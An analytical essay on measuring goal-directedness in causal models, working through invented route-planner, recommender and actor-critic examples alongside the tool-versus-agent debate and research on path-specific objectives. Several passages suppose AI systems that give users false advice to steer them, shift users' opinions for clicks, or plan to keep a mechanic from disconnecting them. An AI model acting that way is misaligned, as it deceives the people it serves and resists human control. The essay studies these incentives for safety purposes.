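A comment under the essay on the mind gives a different kind of counterexample. Companies become very good at reducing their taxes, although nobody in them has a perfect model of tax law. They predict what will work, try it and learn from the result. This shows that optimisation can succeed with a poor model. It doesn't show that optimisation can succeed with no model, because the companies still make predictions between attempts.

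Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system without requiring a mind or a model. It is a physical process that moves predictably towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, even when something disturbs it on the way. The definition applies to the whole system and doesn't separate the optimizer from what it optimizes, so the balance, the rocks and the machine that moves them can together form an optimizing system. This system reaches the heaviest permitted rock from any starting order and despite many disturbances, though not if a rock is chipped too late. The list search also works from any starting order, but a change to a rock after the weighing can't affect the search's choice unless someone updates the list. A route planner depends on its stored map in the same way.

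## A route planner: changing the map, the road and the driver

An experimenter can change a route planner's map, the road the map represents, or the driver who reads the advice. Kenton and colleagues do not discuss route planners, so the verdicts below come from applying their conditions to a small invented example.

Two routes lead from a driver's home to her office. The bridge takes 20 minutes and the ring road takes 30. At 8:00 every morning she asks a planner for the quicker route. The planner adds up the times stored in its map for each route and prints the route with the lower total. If the totals are equal, it prints the bridge route, which comes first in its list. The driver normally takes the route it prints.

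Three object-level variables describe one morning: the printed route D, the driven route R and the arrival time T. The causal graph is D → R → T, which has the same shape as the mouse's. The mechanism of T is the real travel time on each road, and the mechanism of R is the driver's habit of following the advice or not. The mechanism of D is the planner's rule for choosing what to print, including the times in its map. (If the map counted as an input instead, the rule would never change.)

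### Four changes

Each change in the table is a lasting one, in place every morning.

| Change | Times in the map (bridge / ring road) | Real times (bridge / ring road) | Printed route | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 / 30 | 20 / 30 | bridge | 8:20 |
| Someone edits the bridge's map entry to 60 | 60 / 30 | 20 / 30 | ring road | 8:30 |
| Roadworks slow the real bridge to 60, and the map is frozen | 20 / 30 | 60 / 30 | bridge | 9:00 |
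| The same roadworks, with a live traffic feed | 60 / 30 | 60 / 30 | ring road | 8:30 |
| The driver ignores the advice and always takes the ring road | 20 / 30 | 20 / 30 | bridge | 8:30 |

With a frozen map, the planner keeps its route when the bridge becomes three times slower, yet changes it in the case where the bridge is as quick as ever. Leave-one-out discovery finds no arrow from the real travel times to the planner's rule, so this planner is not an agent in relation to the roads.

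The live feed adds that arrow. Printing "bridge" now leads to arrival at 9:00 instead of 8:20, and the planner prints something else. This appears to meet the informal definition without anyone rewriting the program.

The last row shows that another arrow is missing. The driver's habit affects the result of the advice as much as the roads do, but the planner prints the same route whatever her habit is. Suppose she is contrary and always takes the road the planner did not print. Someone who knew this and wanted her to arrive early would print "ring road" to get her onto the bridge, as the mouse aims left when the ice usually carries it the wrong way. The planner prints "bridge", so she takes the ring road and arrives at 8:30.

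Kenton and colleagues draw the corresponding arrow in an example where a human can override a program's commands. Each command affects the world only through another variable, the command as carried out, much as D affects T only through R. The program has no data on whether the human will override a particular command, but it would generally do worse if it ignored the data it has on the human's habits. Its best rule therefore responds to those habits, unlike the route planner's rule.

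### Tool or agent

Google Maps was the main example in a 2012 argument about whether programs like this are agents. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticised the institute, a charity concerned with the risks of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. Holden Karnofsky was then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the idea to his 2011 discussions with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute.

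According to Karnofsky, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the data they have. A tool then summarises the result for its user, whereas an agent carries out the action. Google Maps scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The user can follow the route, discard it or change the settings. Karnofsky concluded that Google Maps is "not an agent". He granted that someone could fit a utility function to its behaviour, but said this was true of any behaviour.

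He also thought that programmers could separate the two steps in most or all modern software. His example was Watson, a program that spoke its answers on the television quiz *Jeopardy!* but could instead have displayed its top candidates with a score for each.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that a planner and an agent would look more alike on the inside than on the outside. Both need a model that predicts the results of actions and a way to find good plans without checking every one. He also doubted that displaying a plan was as simple as it sounded. A powerful program would have to choose among possible explanations, and choosing well might require predicting what the user would believe or do after reading each one.

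Google Maps does not check every route, and Yudkowsky suggested that a designer might use a fast search method that guarantees only a route within a known factor of the best. If the factor were 1.5, such a planner could print the 30-minute ring road while the bridge took 20 minutes. It would print the ring road again after the bridge slowed to 60 minutes, so an experimenter would see no response. To see one, the experimenter could first speed the bridge up to 10 minutes, which would force the planner to print the bridge route.

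### Cutting off the printed route

The arrow from the real travel times to the live-feed planner's rule is terminal only if it passes the disconnection test. It meets the other condition automatically, as the mouse's arrow from the cheese does. To run the test, the experimenter makes the driven route independent of the printed one. Suppose the driver takes the ring road every morning, whatever the planner prints. She then arrives at 8:30 regardless of the bridge.

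Roadworks then raise the bridge's travel time from 20 minutes to 60. The feed updates the map, and the planner switches from printing "bridge" to printing "ring road". The planner's rule still responds to the travel times even though the printed route affects nothing, so the arrow is not terminal. No terminal arrow leads into the rule, so Algorithm 2 labels the printed route a chance variable and finds no agent.

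If an engineer gave the planner a log of the routes the driver actually takes, but the program still scored routes only by the times in its map, it would print the same routes however long the log became. This answers the objection that the test is unfair because the planner has no information about the driver's new habit. A mouse can learn from experience that its choices no longer matter, but this planner can't use such information even when it has it.

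An electronic sign that shows the current crossing time for the bridge affects which road drivers take, and its display changes when the bridge slows down. Without the disconnection test, it might count as an agent. But it would show the same times if every driver ignored it. The planner does more than the sign because it compares routes, but it too would respond to real traffic in the same way whether or not anyone acted on its output.

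### The modelled trip

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* points out that Kenton and colleagues' algorithm assumes that some variables in the model represent agents' utilities. The arrival time may be a poor choice for the planner's utility, since the program never receives it. The program scores routes by their predicted times, so we can apply the test again to variables inside the program.

Let C be the route the search selects, S the simulated trip, and P the predicted time shown on the screen. The graph is C → S → P. A programmer can confirm it by forcing the program to select the ring road and checking that the predicted time changes to 30 minutes. The mechanism of S is the code that turns a route into a list of roads whose times are to be added, and the mechanism of P is the table of stored times.

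Changing the bridge's stored time from 20 to 60 changes the selected route, so an arrow leads from the mechanism of P to the search's rule. The programmer then cuts the selected route off from its effects by making the code simulate the ring road whichever route it receives. Both routes now score 30. The same change to the bridge's stored time affects neither score, and the search returns the bridge before and after the change because the bridge comes first in the list.

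Always simulating the bridge also leaves the two routes tied, with both scoring 20 before the change and 60 after it. The search stops responding under every such cut, so the arrow is terminal. Algorithm 2 therefore labels the selected route a decision and the predicted time a utility.

The search needs no separate information about the cut, because every score it compares comes from the altered code. It also passes the test that the printed route failed with the contrary driver. If the programmer makes the code simulate the opposite road, the search selects the ring road, because selecting it now produces a simulated trip over the bridge.

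The planner is thus an agent in relation to modelled outcomes but not real ones. These results are compatible because they concern different variables. The first shows that something inside the program selects by a score, which is close to what Hubinger and colleagues mean by an optimizer. But a planner with a frozen map also counts as an agent in relation to modelled outcomes, so this result doesn't show whether the planner influences actual traffic.

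### A vehicle that models its own steering

Now suppose the planner belongs to a driverless car and commands its steering. Its model includes the likely effect of each command. Let *a* be the probability that the car crosses the bridge after the command "bridge", and *c* the probability that it crosses the bridge after the command "ring road". Let *b* and *r* be the travel times on the bridge and the ring road. The expected times are:

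- after "bridge": *ab* + (1 − *a*)*r*
- after "ring road": *cb* + (1 − *c*)*r*

Subtracting the second from the first gives (*a* − *c*)(*b* − *r*). The first factor measures how much the command influences the car, and the second measures how much the roads differ. The planner commands "bridge" when the product is negative.

With working steering, *a* is 1 and *c* is 0, so commanding "bridge" saves 10 minutes. If the steering were unreliable, with *a* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.4, the expected times would be 21 and 26 minutes, and the command would save only 5 minutes.

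Suppose a mechanic disconnects the steering and a remote operator drives the car along the ring road every morning. Someone enters this in the planner's model, so that *a* and *c* are both 0. The product is now zero whatever the bridge's travel time, so raising that time from 20 minutes to 60 no longer changes the command. The planner returns the first route in its list both times. It would do the same wherever the operator drove the car, as long as its model was correct. This planner passes the disconnection test in relation to the real arrival time.

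The printing planner compares only *b* and *r*, as if *a* were always 1 and *c* always 0. The two planners get different verdicts because only the vehicle's planner models the effects of its own output. This difference also depends on how the vehicle's planner breaks ties. If it chose the route with the lower stored time whenever the expected times were equal, it would still respond to traffic after the disconnection.

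The vehicle's planner still depends on its model being correct. If someone wrongly enters into the model that the steering is disconnected, the planner will keep commanding "bridge" even when the bridge takes an hour and the steering works. If the steering fails and the planner cannot detect this, it will keep responding to traffic, though this would not be a fair test. A live feed can keep the model's travel times up to date, and a sensor that compares the commanded direction with the actual one can update its information about the steering.

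### Displaying a route and driving it

Karnofsky's distinction between displaying an action and carrying it out is independent of what the model represents. Combining the two distinctions gives four cases.

| | Score assumes that the output takes effect | Score includes what the output will lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Displays the route | ordinary route planner: fails the disconnection test | adviser that predicts how the driver will react: passes if informed |
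| Drives the route | car that always assumes its steering works: fails | car that models its own steering: passes if informed |

The car that always assumes its steering works is an awkward case for the definition. It drives itself to the office and avoids traffic on the way, so Karnofsky would presumably call it an agent, as would most people. But it fails the test because it would keep replanning around traffic even with its wheels off the ground. In normal use it behaves exactly like the car that models its steering. With only two routes, the two cars make the same choice whenever commanding a road makes that road more likely, so they differ only when the steering has no effect or the opposite effect. It seems strange for agency to depend on a fault that may never occur.

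The difference matters partly because a search can select actions that keep its steering connected only if its model represents the connection. The car whose model simply assumes the steering is connected may be very good at reaching the office, but it cannot plan to prevent a mechanic from disconnecting the wheels.

The adviser that predicts its user's reaction shows why Yudkowsky's doubts about displaying a plan matter. Karnofsky wrote that Google Maps has "no reason to try to 'trick' me". This is true of the ordinary planner, which displays the bridge because that route takes less time in its map. But an adviser that predicted what a contrary driver would do, and scored its advice by when she arrived, would tell her that the ring road was best so that she would take the bridge. This adviser only displays routes, yet it passes the disconnection test and gives false advice, both because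 its score includes the effect of the advice on her.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists a related danger of question-answering systems, which is that their responses might manipulate users into asking easy questions. A search that scored answers without regard to their effect on users could still push users toward easy questions by accident, but it would not select answers because they did so.

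### Leaving out the driven route

The verdict on the live-feed planner also depends on whether the model includes the driven route. Suppose a modeller keeps only the printed route D and the arrival time T. The disconnection test then requires an experimenter to make T independent of D, and there are at least two ways to do this.

- Roadworks slow the bridge to 30 minutes, and the driver continues to follow the advice. She arrives at 8:30 by either road.
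- The driver ignores the advice and always takes the ring road. She arrives at 8:30, however long the bridge takes.

Both changes give the same function from D to T, because the driver arrives at 8:30 whichever route the planner prints. They are therefore the same setting of T's mechanism in the two-variable model. But they can affect the planner differently. It prints the bridge, the first route in its list, when the roads are equal, but prints the ring road when the driver ignores the advice and the bridge takes 60 minutes.

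An experimenter who cuts the connection only by making the roads equal will conclude that the planner passes, because it prints the bridge whether both roads take 30 minutes or both take 40, and its response seems to have disappeared. Telling the driver to ignore the advice will lead the experimenter to conclude that the planner fails. Kenton and colleagues require modellers to know exactly how to set each mechanism, and "make every route lead to 8:30" is too ambiguous to meet this standard. Including R removes the ambiguity, because the test then applies to the driver's habit. Making the roads equal changes the mechanism of T and leaves D connected to R.

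When the vehicle's planner is properly informed of either change, it returns the first route in its list, because the product (*a* − *c*)(*b* − *r*) is zero if either factor is zero. Before settling on a list of variables, an experimenter can look for two changes that give every possible output the same result. The experimenter can then make sure that the system can receive information about both changes, and compare its output after each. If the outputs differ, the system is responding to something other than the results of its output.

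### Do the designers make the planner an agent?

A thermostat passes the disconnection test when it is considered together with its designers, and so does the live-feed planner. If all the planner's users began to ignore its routes, the company would probably notice and eventually stop paying for the traffic feed. Changes to the bridge would then no longer affect the printed route. The company and the planner together therefore pass the test, as long as the experimenter waits for the company to react. That might take months, during which the planner would keep responding to traffic even though nobody was using its routes.

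This result depends on the users as a whole. If only the driver in our example ignores the advice, the company will not notice, and the planner will keep adjusting her routes. The company may also care about her arrival time only because satisfied users bring in money. If its income no longer depended on travel times, and it then stopped responding to changes in them, its utility would be income, and the arrival time would be only a means to it, like the mouse's position.

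A printed road atlas also passes when considered together with its publisher, as a plug does with its plumber. Unlike an atlas or a thermostat, the planner adapts to a slow bridge by itself, within minutes. Only the response to disconnection comes from the company. The designers' reaction therefore makes the larger system an agent, but the planner still lacks one of the two abilities it would need to pass alone.

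### Advice to a thousand drivers

So far, the planner's advice has affected only one driver's journey. Some readers of the 2012 exchange pointed out that a widely used planner's advice affects traffic across a whole city. Its output then changes the travel times it uses as input.

Suppose 1,000 drivers ask for a route every hour and all follow the advice. The bridge takes 20 minutes to cross when empty, and every 50 cars in an hour add one minute. The ring road always takes 30 minutes. In the first hour, the live-feed planner reads 20 minutes for the bridge and sends everyone there, which raises the crossing time to 40. In the next hour, it sends everyone to the ring road, and the bridge empties. The cycle then repeats, and the average journey takes 35 minutes.

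The planner receives the effects of its advice through the feed, but it does not predict them. It still fails the disconnection test. If all 1,000 drivers ignored the advice, it would continue to switch routes whenever roadworks made the bridge slower than the ring road.

A planner that predicted the crowding could do better by dividing the drivers. To minimise the average time, it would send 250 over the bridge, which would then take 25 minutes, and 750 along the ring road, for an average of 28.75 minutes. If someone told this planner that the drivers no longer followed its advice, it would predict the same result for every division and stop responding to the roads. It would pass the disconnection test for the same reason as the vehicle's planner.

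Designers may prefer a system that ignores its own influence. In a forum discussion of question-answering systems, one commenter proposed that the system make each prediction as if it were about to print a blank sheet of paper. A route planner built this way would predict the traffic that would occur without its advice. It would fail the disconnection test by design, and it could not choose its advice for the effect on other drivers. But its predictions would become less accurate as more people followed its advice. If everyone would otherwise take the ring road, the planner would always predict a 20-minute crossing and recommend the bridge. This prediction would be wrong by about a second if one driver followed the advice, and by 20 minutes if 1,000 did.

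## A recommender that searches over a model of its user

A planner that predicts traffic as if nobody will read its advice cannot choose the advice for its effect on drivers. A recommender system, which chooses the posts, videos or products to show each user, could be restricted in a similar way. If it maximises clicks, it may gain by changing its users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues describe the worry that such systems nudge people towards extreme views, which are easier to predict and so easier to match with content that people will click on. *Agent Incentives* (2021), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, proposes scoring the recommender on the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of the user's actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues, whose paper Everitt co-wrote, later questioned whether this is enough.

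### Five variables and a missing arrow

The proposal describes one recommendation with five variables:

- H1, the user's initial opinion
- M, a model of that opinion, which the recommender can read
- D, the recommendation
- H2, the user's opinion after seeing the content
- U, the predicted number of clicks, which depends on M and D

In an ordinary recommender, U is the number of real clicks. It depends on H2, because people click on what appeals to them now. The proposal removes the arrow from H2 to U. The recommendation can still change the user's opinion, but the changed opinion no longer affects U.

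The case for safety rests on whether the system has an *instrumental control incentive*. A system has one over a variable if it can affect its utility by way of that variable. The recommender has one over the user's opinion if the expected number of clicks changes when we keep the best recommendation but set the opinion to what a different recommendation would have produced. *Agent Incentives* shows that, for a single decision, such an incentive is possible only if the diagram has a path of arrows from the decision through the variable to the utility. The ordinary recommender has the path D → H2 → U, but the redesigned one has no path from H2 to U and so has no incentive to change opinions.

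*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, used the shorter term "control incentive". In a forum discussion, the team explained that they had added "instrumental" to distinguish control that serves a goal from control that is a side effect. A recommender without an instrumental control incentive may still change its user's opinions as a side effect.

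### How the opinion gets back in

Kenton and colleagues reply that the diagram does not show where the predictions come from. Engineers usually fit the model to records of past clicks. If people begin to react differently to some kind of content, a model refitted to the new records will predict different numbers of clicks, and a recommender that maximises predicted clicks will then adopt a different policy.

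The mechanism of H2 is the way content changes opinions, the mechanism of U is the formula that turns M and D into predicted clicks, and the mechanism of D is the recommender's policy. The path runs from H2's mechanism through U's to D's. Kenton and colleagues interpret this path as a sign that the recommender influences people in a goal-directed way, because its behaviour adapts to changes in how its recommendations affect them.

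The five-variable diagram is still correct, but incomplete. If an experimenter changed one user's later opinion, that user's predicted clicks would stay the same, so no arrow belongs between H2 and U. The arrow between their mechanisms exists because the engineers learned the formula from many earlier users whose opinions had changed.

Under the paper's conditions, Algorithm 2 does not reveal the problem. The arrow from the formula to the policy is terminal, since the policy responds to predicted clicks for their own sake. The arrow from the opinion mechanism to the formula fails the disconnection test, because predicted clicks have nothing downstream to cut and the formula keeps responding. Algorithm 2 therefore labels the predicted clicks a utility and returns the same five-variable diagram. Kenton and colleagues note that non-terminal arrows into a mechanism generally disappear in this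 translation, so a modeller must inspect the mechanisms themselves.

### Two models of the same users

The following example uses invented click rates. A recommender chooses either ten mild posts or ten extreme posts for each session. Users who hold their original opinion click on 50% of mild posts and 30% of extreme ones. After five extreme posts, a share *s* of these users change their opinion and then click on 90% of extreme posts and 10% of mild ones. Mild posts don't change anyone's opinion.

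A mild session yields 5 clicks on average. An extreme session yields 1.5 clicks from the first five posts and 5 × (0.9*s* + 0.3(1 − *s*)) from the rest, for a total of 3 + 3*s*.

Engineers could build the click predictor in two ways. A past-reactions model stores the average number of clicks in past sessions of each kind. An initial-opinion model takes the click rate on only the first post of each session, before any opinion has changed, and multiplies it by ten. It therefore predicts 5 clicks for mild posts and 3 for extreme ones.

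| Share who change their opinion | Past-reactions model (mild / extreme) | Its recommender shows | Initial-opinion model (mild / extreme) | Its recommender shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 / 5.7 | extreme | 5 / 3 | mild |
| 20% | 5 / 3.6 | mild | 5 / 3 | mild |

Only the first recommender switches when people become harder to influence. The past-reactions model stores two averages and has no variable for opinions, but the click counts already reflect the extreme posts' effect on opinions. If a programmer holds both averages fixed, changing *s* doesn't change the recommendation, so *s* affects the recommendation only through those averages.

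The recommender switches only if someone refits the model. Otherwise it keeps showing extreme posts, which now get 3.6 clicks, much as a planner whose map is never updated keeps sending drivers over a slow bridge. Even refitting can fail. If *s* rises from 20% to 90% while the recommender shows only mild posts, the records contain no recent extreme sessions, so refitting won't detect the change. Showing a few users a randomly chosen kind of post would solve this.

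With suitable records, the recommender can even respond to disconnection from its real users. Suppose a fault makes the app show mild posts to everyone, whatever the recommender chooses. If the records pair each choice with the clicks that followed, both choices will average 5 clicks, and the refitted model will give the recommender no reason to respond to *s*. The recommender and its refitting process together then pass the disconnection test for real clicks. If the records instead list the posts that people saw, including extreme posts from another part of the app, changes in *s* will still affect the choice, and the two together fail the test.

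### Withholding credit for changed opinions

Kenton and colleagues think that Everitt and his co-authors probably had a different kind of prediction in mind. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) describe it in more detail in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world *delicate* if a reward for it is hard to specify and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. Political beliefs are one example. Their method gives a system no credit for anything it achieves by changing the delicate part.

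To do this, the designer picks a default action. The score for any other action is the utility it would produce if the delicate variable had the value it takes under the default and everything else responded as usual. In the example with two kinds of posts, if the default is a mild session, opinions stay as they were and an extreme session scores 10 × 0.3 = 3.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short route. The agent can push the person into the river and take the short route for a reward of 10, or take the long route for a reward of 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person. A path-specific agent scores its options as if the person will stay on the path, which makes the short route worthless, so it takes the long one. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short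 route.

A path-specific recommender has the same flexibility. Users who arrive with the changed opinion will click on 9 of 10 extreme posts and 1 of 10 mild ones, so the recommender shows them extreme posts. This is reasonable if they changed their minds elsewhere. But if their opinion changed as a side effect of the recommender's choices in an earlier session, a recommender that takes each session's opening opinion as given will choose posts to suit a change it caused.

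Designers can estimate the delicate variable's "natural" value in several ways. They can keep it at its current value, and Farquhar and colleagues put the 2021 proposal in this category. They can assume a rule for how it changes over time. Or they can simulate what would happen under a trustworthy default policy, which Farquhar and colleagues consider the most principled approach.

In the invented example, the choice of default affects whether a path leads from the opinion mechanism to the policy. Suppose the default policy chooses between mild and extreme sessions by coin toss. Half the users would then see extreme posts, and *s*/2 of all users would change their opinion midway. Against that mixture of opinions, an extreme session scores 3 + 1.5*s* clicks and a mild one 5 − *s*. At *s* = 90%, the scores are 4.35 and 4.1, so the recommender shows extreme posts. At *s* = 20%, they are 3.3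 and 4.8, so it shows mild ones.

This recommender switches just as the past-reactions one does, although it gets no credit for changing opinions. It makes the choices an ordinary recommender would make if a television campaign were changing the same share of minds whatever the app showed. The path Kenton and colleagues identified is therefore weaker evidence than they suggest. It shows that the policy responds to how opinions change, which a system may do because it benefits from changing them or because it expects them to change anyway.

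### Predicting people who never existed

The initial-opinion model in the example is easy to build because each session has a clean first post, whereas real users have a history. A commenter in the forum discussion pointed out that the proposal needs a fairly accurate model of each person's original opinion, which engineers could hardly build from that person's clicks alone. They would have to pool data from many users, which would make original and influenced opinions very difficult to separate. The commenter thought that learning from a single post per user would avoid this problem but would discard much of the training data (nine posts in ten in the example).

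*Counterfactual control incentives* (Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, 2021) raises a deeper problem. A mobile game matches a new player with a stronger opponent who wields an expensive mace. The player loses, comes to overvalue the mace and buys one. The designers try to remove the incentive for this trick by scoring each match by what the player would have bought with their original opinion of the weapons. But watching the opponent also teaches the player how to fight with a mace, and in the data the new skill and the new opinion always occur together.

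To compute the score, the system must predict what a player with the skill and the old opinion would buy, but no such player appears in the data. One model that fits the data attributes the purchases to the opinion, and with that model the method works as intended. Another model fits equally well but attributes the purchases to the skill. It predicts that the player will buy the mace despite the old opinion, so the system goes on arranging the same matches. Even if a few such players exist, they may be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores which weapon is stronger and buys the mace for its looks. This artist's behaviour then determines how the system treats everyone.

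Farquhar and colleagues accept much of this. They write that no experiment can identify the quantity their method needs, except for effects within a single time step. A simulation can supply it, and further assumptions may allow an approximation. Designers must also choose the right causal graph, find some way to observe opinions, and decide which parts of the world are delicate.

A recommender may also change opinions without any incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and all users became more interested in whatever they saw. Over 2,000 steps, a population of small neural networks learned to predict clicks, and every ten steps copies of the best-scoring networks replaced the worst. In the path-specific versions, the researchers computed these scores with users'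 preferences held at their starting values or set to what a default would have produced.

Across 100 repetitions, all the path-specific versions changed users' preferences less than the ordinary version did. They lost no meaningful accuracy and took less than 15% longer to train. But preferences still drifted, and some drift occurred even when the recommendations were random. An accurate recommender speeds up the drift because it shows people the same topics more often. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing an incentive makes a system safe only where undirected behaviour does little harm. They call such an environment *stable* and concede that stability is hard to prove.

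### When to trust an incentive diagram

Kenton and colleagues use the recommender to argue that if two systems with the same diagram can have different incentives, modellers cannot infer those incentives from the diagram alone. They conclude that such inferences are reliable only when no mechanism other than a decision rule has incoming arrows. The click formula breaks this condition as soon as engineers fit it to people's reactions.

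Modellers often make the even stronger assumption that changing one mechanism never changes another. In the standard example, countries differ in altitude, but the same physical law relates altitude to air temperature in all of them. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider their weaker condition often reasonable. It is much less reasonable for scores that a system has learned from data, because fitting a score to data makes it depend on the world that produced the data.

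Taken strictly, the condition also excludes the initial-opinion model. If people with their original opinion began to click on 60% of extreme posts, that model would predict 6 clicks for an extreme session, and its recommender would switch. A diagram with a variable for real clicks would therefore have an arrow from the mechanism of those clicks to the click formula. Yet this recommender does not account for the effect of posts on opinions, which was the original concern. A modeller interested in one kind of influence can learn more by testing the arrow for that influence than by requiring that there be no arrows.

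### Recommenders trained on predicted users

Commercial systems now use predicted reactions much as the proposal does, though to increase engagement. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation*, describe one that runs on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. Each item has a code made of several parts. A generator trained on past behaviour builds the code part by part, while a search keeps only the most promising partial codes. A separate reward model predicts feedback such as clicks and gifts. At each step, the search ranks a candidate *j* by

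log *P*(*j*) + *R*(*j*)/*β*,

where *P* is the generator's probability, *R* is the predicted reward, and *β* determines how closely the search follows the generator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one candidate has a probability of 0.6 and a reward of 0, and another has a probability of 0.4 and a reward of 1. At *β* = 5, the first ranks higher, with −0.51 against −0.72. At *β* = 1, the second does, with 0.08 against −0.51.

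This is literally an internal optimiser, and engineers can redirect it by changing the reward model without retraining the generator. Yang and colleagues want the reward to reflect what users do after they see an item, so the system is closer to the past-reactions model than to the initial-opinion model. If content began to affect people differently, the search would reflect the change once the reward model was retrained.

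Other Kuaishou systems use predicted reactions during training. In *OneRec*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a reward model to predict users' preferences and used its predictions to adjust their recommender. The later *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) gives results from live use, where the system handled about a quarter of requests. Time spent rose by 0.54% in the main app and 1.24% in a lighter version. These figures compare a new architecture with the old one, so they don't isolate the effect of the reward model, and time in the app can rise whether or not anyone's tastes change.

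*Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025) offers clearer evidence that training optimises for the predicted user when predictions and behaviour differ. It compares four rewards on records of Amazon purchases. One is given only for naming the correct item, and another adds a penalty for wrong items that are harder to tell from the right one. The other two are proxies, one based on similarity in meaning to the correct item and the other on the score a second recommendation model assigns. With both proxies, the reward kept rising while the accuracy of the recommendations fell. Adding the penalty to the simple reward, by contrast, improved a standard measure of ranking quality by 3.11% on one set of products and 3.95% on another. Accuracy here means agreement with recorded behaviour, so the experiment doesn't measure any effect on users' tastes.

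Simulated users can have tastes that change. In *SimUSER* (2025), language models simulated 50 film viewers, and a recommender offered them only action and horror films. The viewers rated 500 randomly chosen films after 5, 20 and 50 pages of recommendations. Ratings for action and horror tended to rise, particularly after more than 20 pages, while very different genres generally received lower ratings. The recommender followed a fixed rule, so it could not exploit this effect, but one trained against such viewers could.

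Simulated users would also make the causal test practical, because an experimenter can change how they react. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon* (2026) gives each simulated user a list of recent selections and an instruction to choose consistently with its persona and previous interactions. An experimenter could train one recommender against these users and another against users whose prompts omit their history. If the two recommenders learned different policies, that would show that training responds to the effect of past selections on later choices. To find out whether the recommender exploits that effect or merely anticipates it, the experimenter could train a third one against users whose histories change in the same way whatever it recommends.

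## An actor that follows a critic's scores

A recommender that maximises predicted clicks pursues a number that another part of the system produces. Actor-critic methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms, divide the work similarly. An *actor* chooses actions, and a *critic* estimates how much reward each action will bring. The actor follows the critic's estimates rather than the reward itself, yet the system as a whole seems to pursue reward. Kenton and colleagues use the simplest version, with one action per run, to show how a plausible diagram can hide what such a system influences.

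### Two objectives

The critic reports a list of scores, Q, with one score for each possible action. The actor picks an action, A. The action changes the state of the world, S, and the state determines the reward, R. The two parts have different utilities:

- The actor's utility is the critic's score for the action it picks, Y = Q(A).
- The critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)², which is zero if the score matches the reward and negative otherwise.

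If the reward is partly random, the critic does best by reporting the average reward. Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.74 and 0 otherwise. A critic that reports 1 for this action gets −0.26 on average. A critic that reports 0.74 gets about −0.19, and no other report does better.

Suppose a robot can pull a left or a right lever. The right lever lights a lamp with probability 0.8 and the left lever with probability 0.2. A dispenser gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 if the lamp is lit and 0.1 if it is dark. Pulling the right lever therefore earns the reward with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and pulling the left lever with probability 0.26. An accurate critic assigns the levers these scores, and the actor pulls the right lever.

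Now suppose an engineer swaps the wiring, so that the left lever is the one that usually lights the lamp.

| Change | Scores (left / right) | Lever pulled | Chance of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 / 0.74 | right | 0.74 |
| Wiring swapped, critic held fixed | 0.26 / 0.74 | right | 0.26 |
| Wiring swapped, critic relearns both scores | 0.74 / 0.26 | left | 0.74 |
| Wiring unchanged, someone swaps the scores | 0.74 / 0.26 | left | 0.26 |

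The actor follows the critic's scores in every row, including the last, where it loses most of the reward by doing so. It adapts to the change in the wiring only if the critic relearns.

### Which rule responds to what

Leave-one-out discovery finds an arrow from the mechanism of the state, here the wiring, to the critic's rule. If the experimenter makes the actor always pull the right lever and then swaps the wiring, the critic's best score for that lever falls from 0.74 to 0.26. Another arrow runs from the critic's rule to the actor's rule, so the wiring affects the actor through the critic. No arrow runs directly from the wiring to the actor's rule, because the actor does not respond to the wiring while the experimenter holds the scores fixed.

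The terminal arrows come from the mechanisms of the two utilities, W for the critic and Y for the actor. The arrow from the wiring to the critic is not terminal, because the critic would not respond to the wiring if the dispenser ignored the lamp.

The actor's terminal arrow is easy to check in the example. If a programmer changes the lookup to swap the two levers' scores, the actor switches levers. If the lookup instead returns the same entry of the list for both levers, the actor has no reason to prefer either one, no matter which entry the programmer chooses.

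Taken alone, the actor is an agent whose utility is the critic's score, a number inside the system. If the critic scored the right lever at 5, the actor's utility for pulling it would be 5, although the dispenser never gives out more than 1. Similarly, the utility of the search inside the route planner depended on predicted travel times, not the actual ones.

### A diagram with one agent too few

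Kenton and colleagues report that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, privately questioned in 2019 whether incentive diagrams were reliable, because a modeller could reasonably draw the actor-critic system with the critic as its only agent. The actor only picks the action with the highest score, so it is easy to mistake for a fixed part of the system.

In that diagram, the critic's report affects Y, which affects W. Neither the state nor the reward is on the path from Q to W, so the path criterion in *Agent Incentives* rules out an instrumental control incentive over either. The diagram therefore implies that the system is not trying to influence them. Kenton and colleagues consider this plainly wrong. In the example, the system learns to light the lamp, and if someone swaps the wiring, it learns to use the other lever.

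Treating the actor as the only agent does not help. Its action affects the lamp and the reward, but neither affects Y, the score the actor receives. Jørgensen and colleagues note that, under the criterion, neither part appears to have an incentive to influence the state, even though the two parts together reliably influence it.

The diagram of a single run cannot show how the actor adapts to the critic. *Agent Incentives* covers diagrams with one decision, and mentions that modellers can reduce several decisions to one by filling in policies for the later ones. Filling in a fixed policy for the actor has a similar effect here, removing the step by which a change in the critic's scores changes what happens to the lamp.

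Kenton and colleagues offer two better diagrams. The one their algorithms produce has two agents, the critic with utility W and the actor with utility Y. This rules out Christiano's diagram, which omits one of the decisions and its utility. But the two-agent diagram does not show what the system has an incentive to influence, because the criterion for this applies to single agents. Kenton and colleagues say that researchers would need to develop a concept for several agents, and that it should capture the actor and critic's joint influence on the state and reward.

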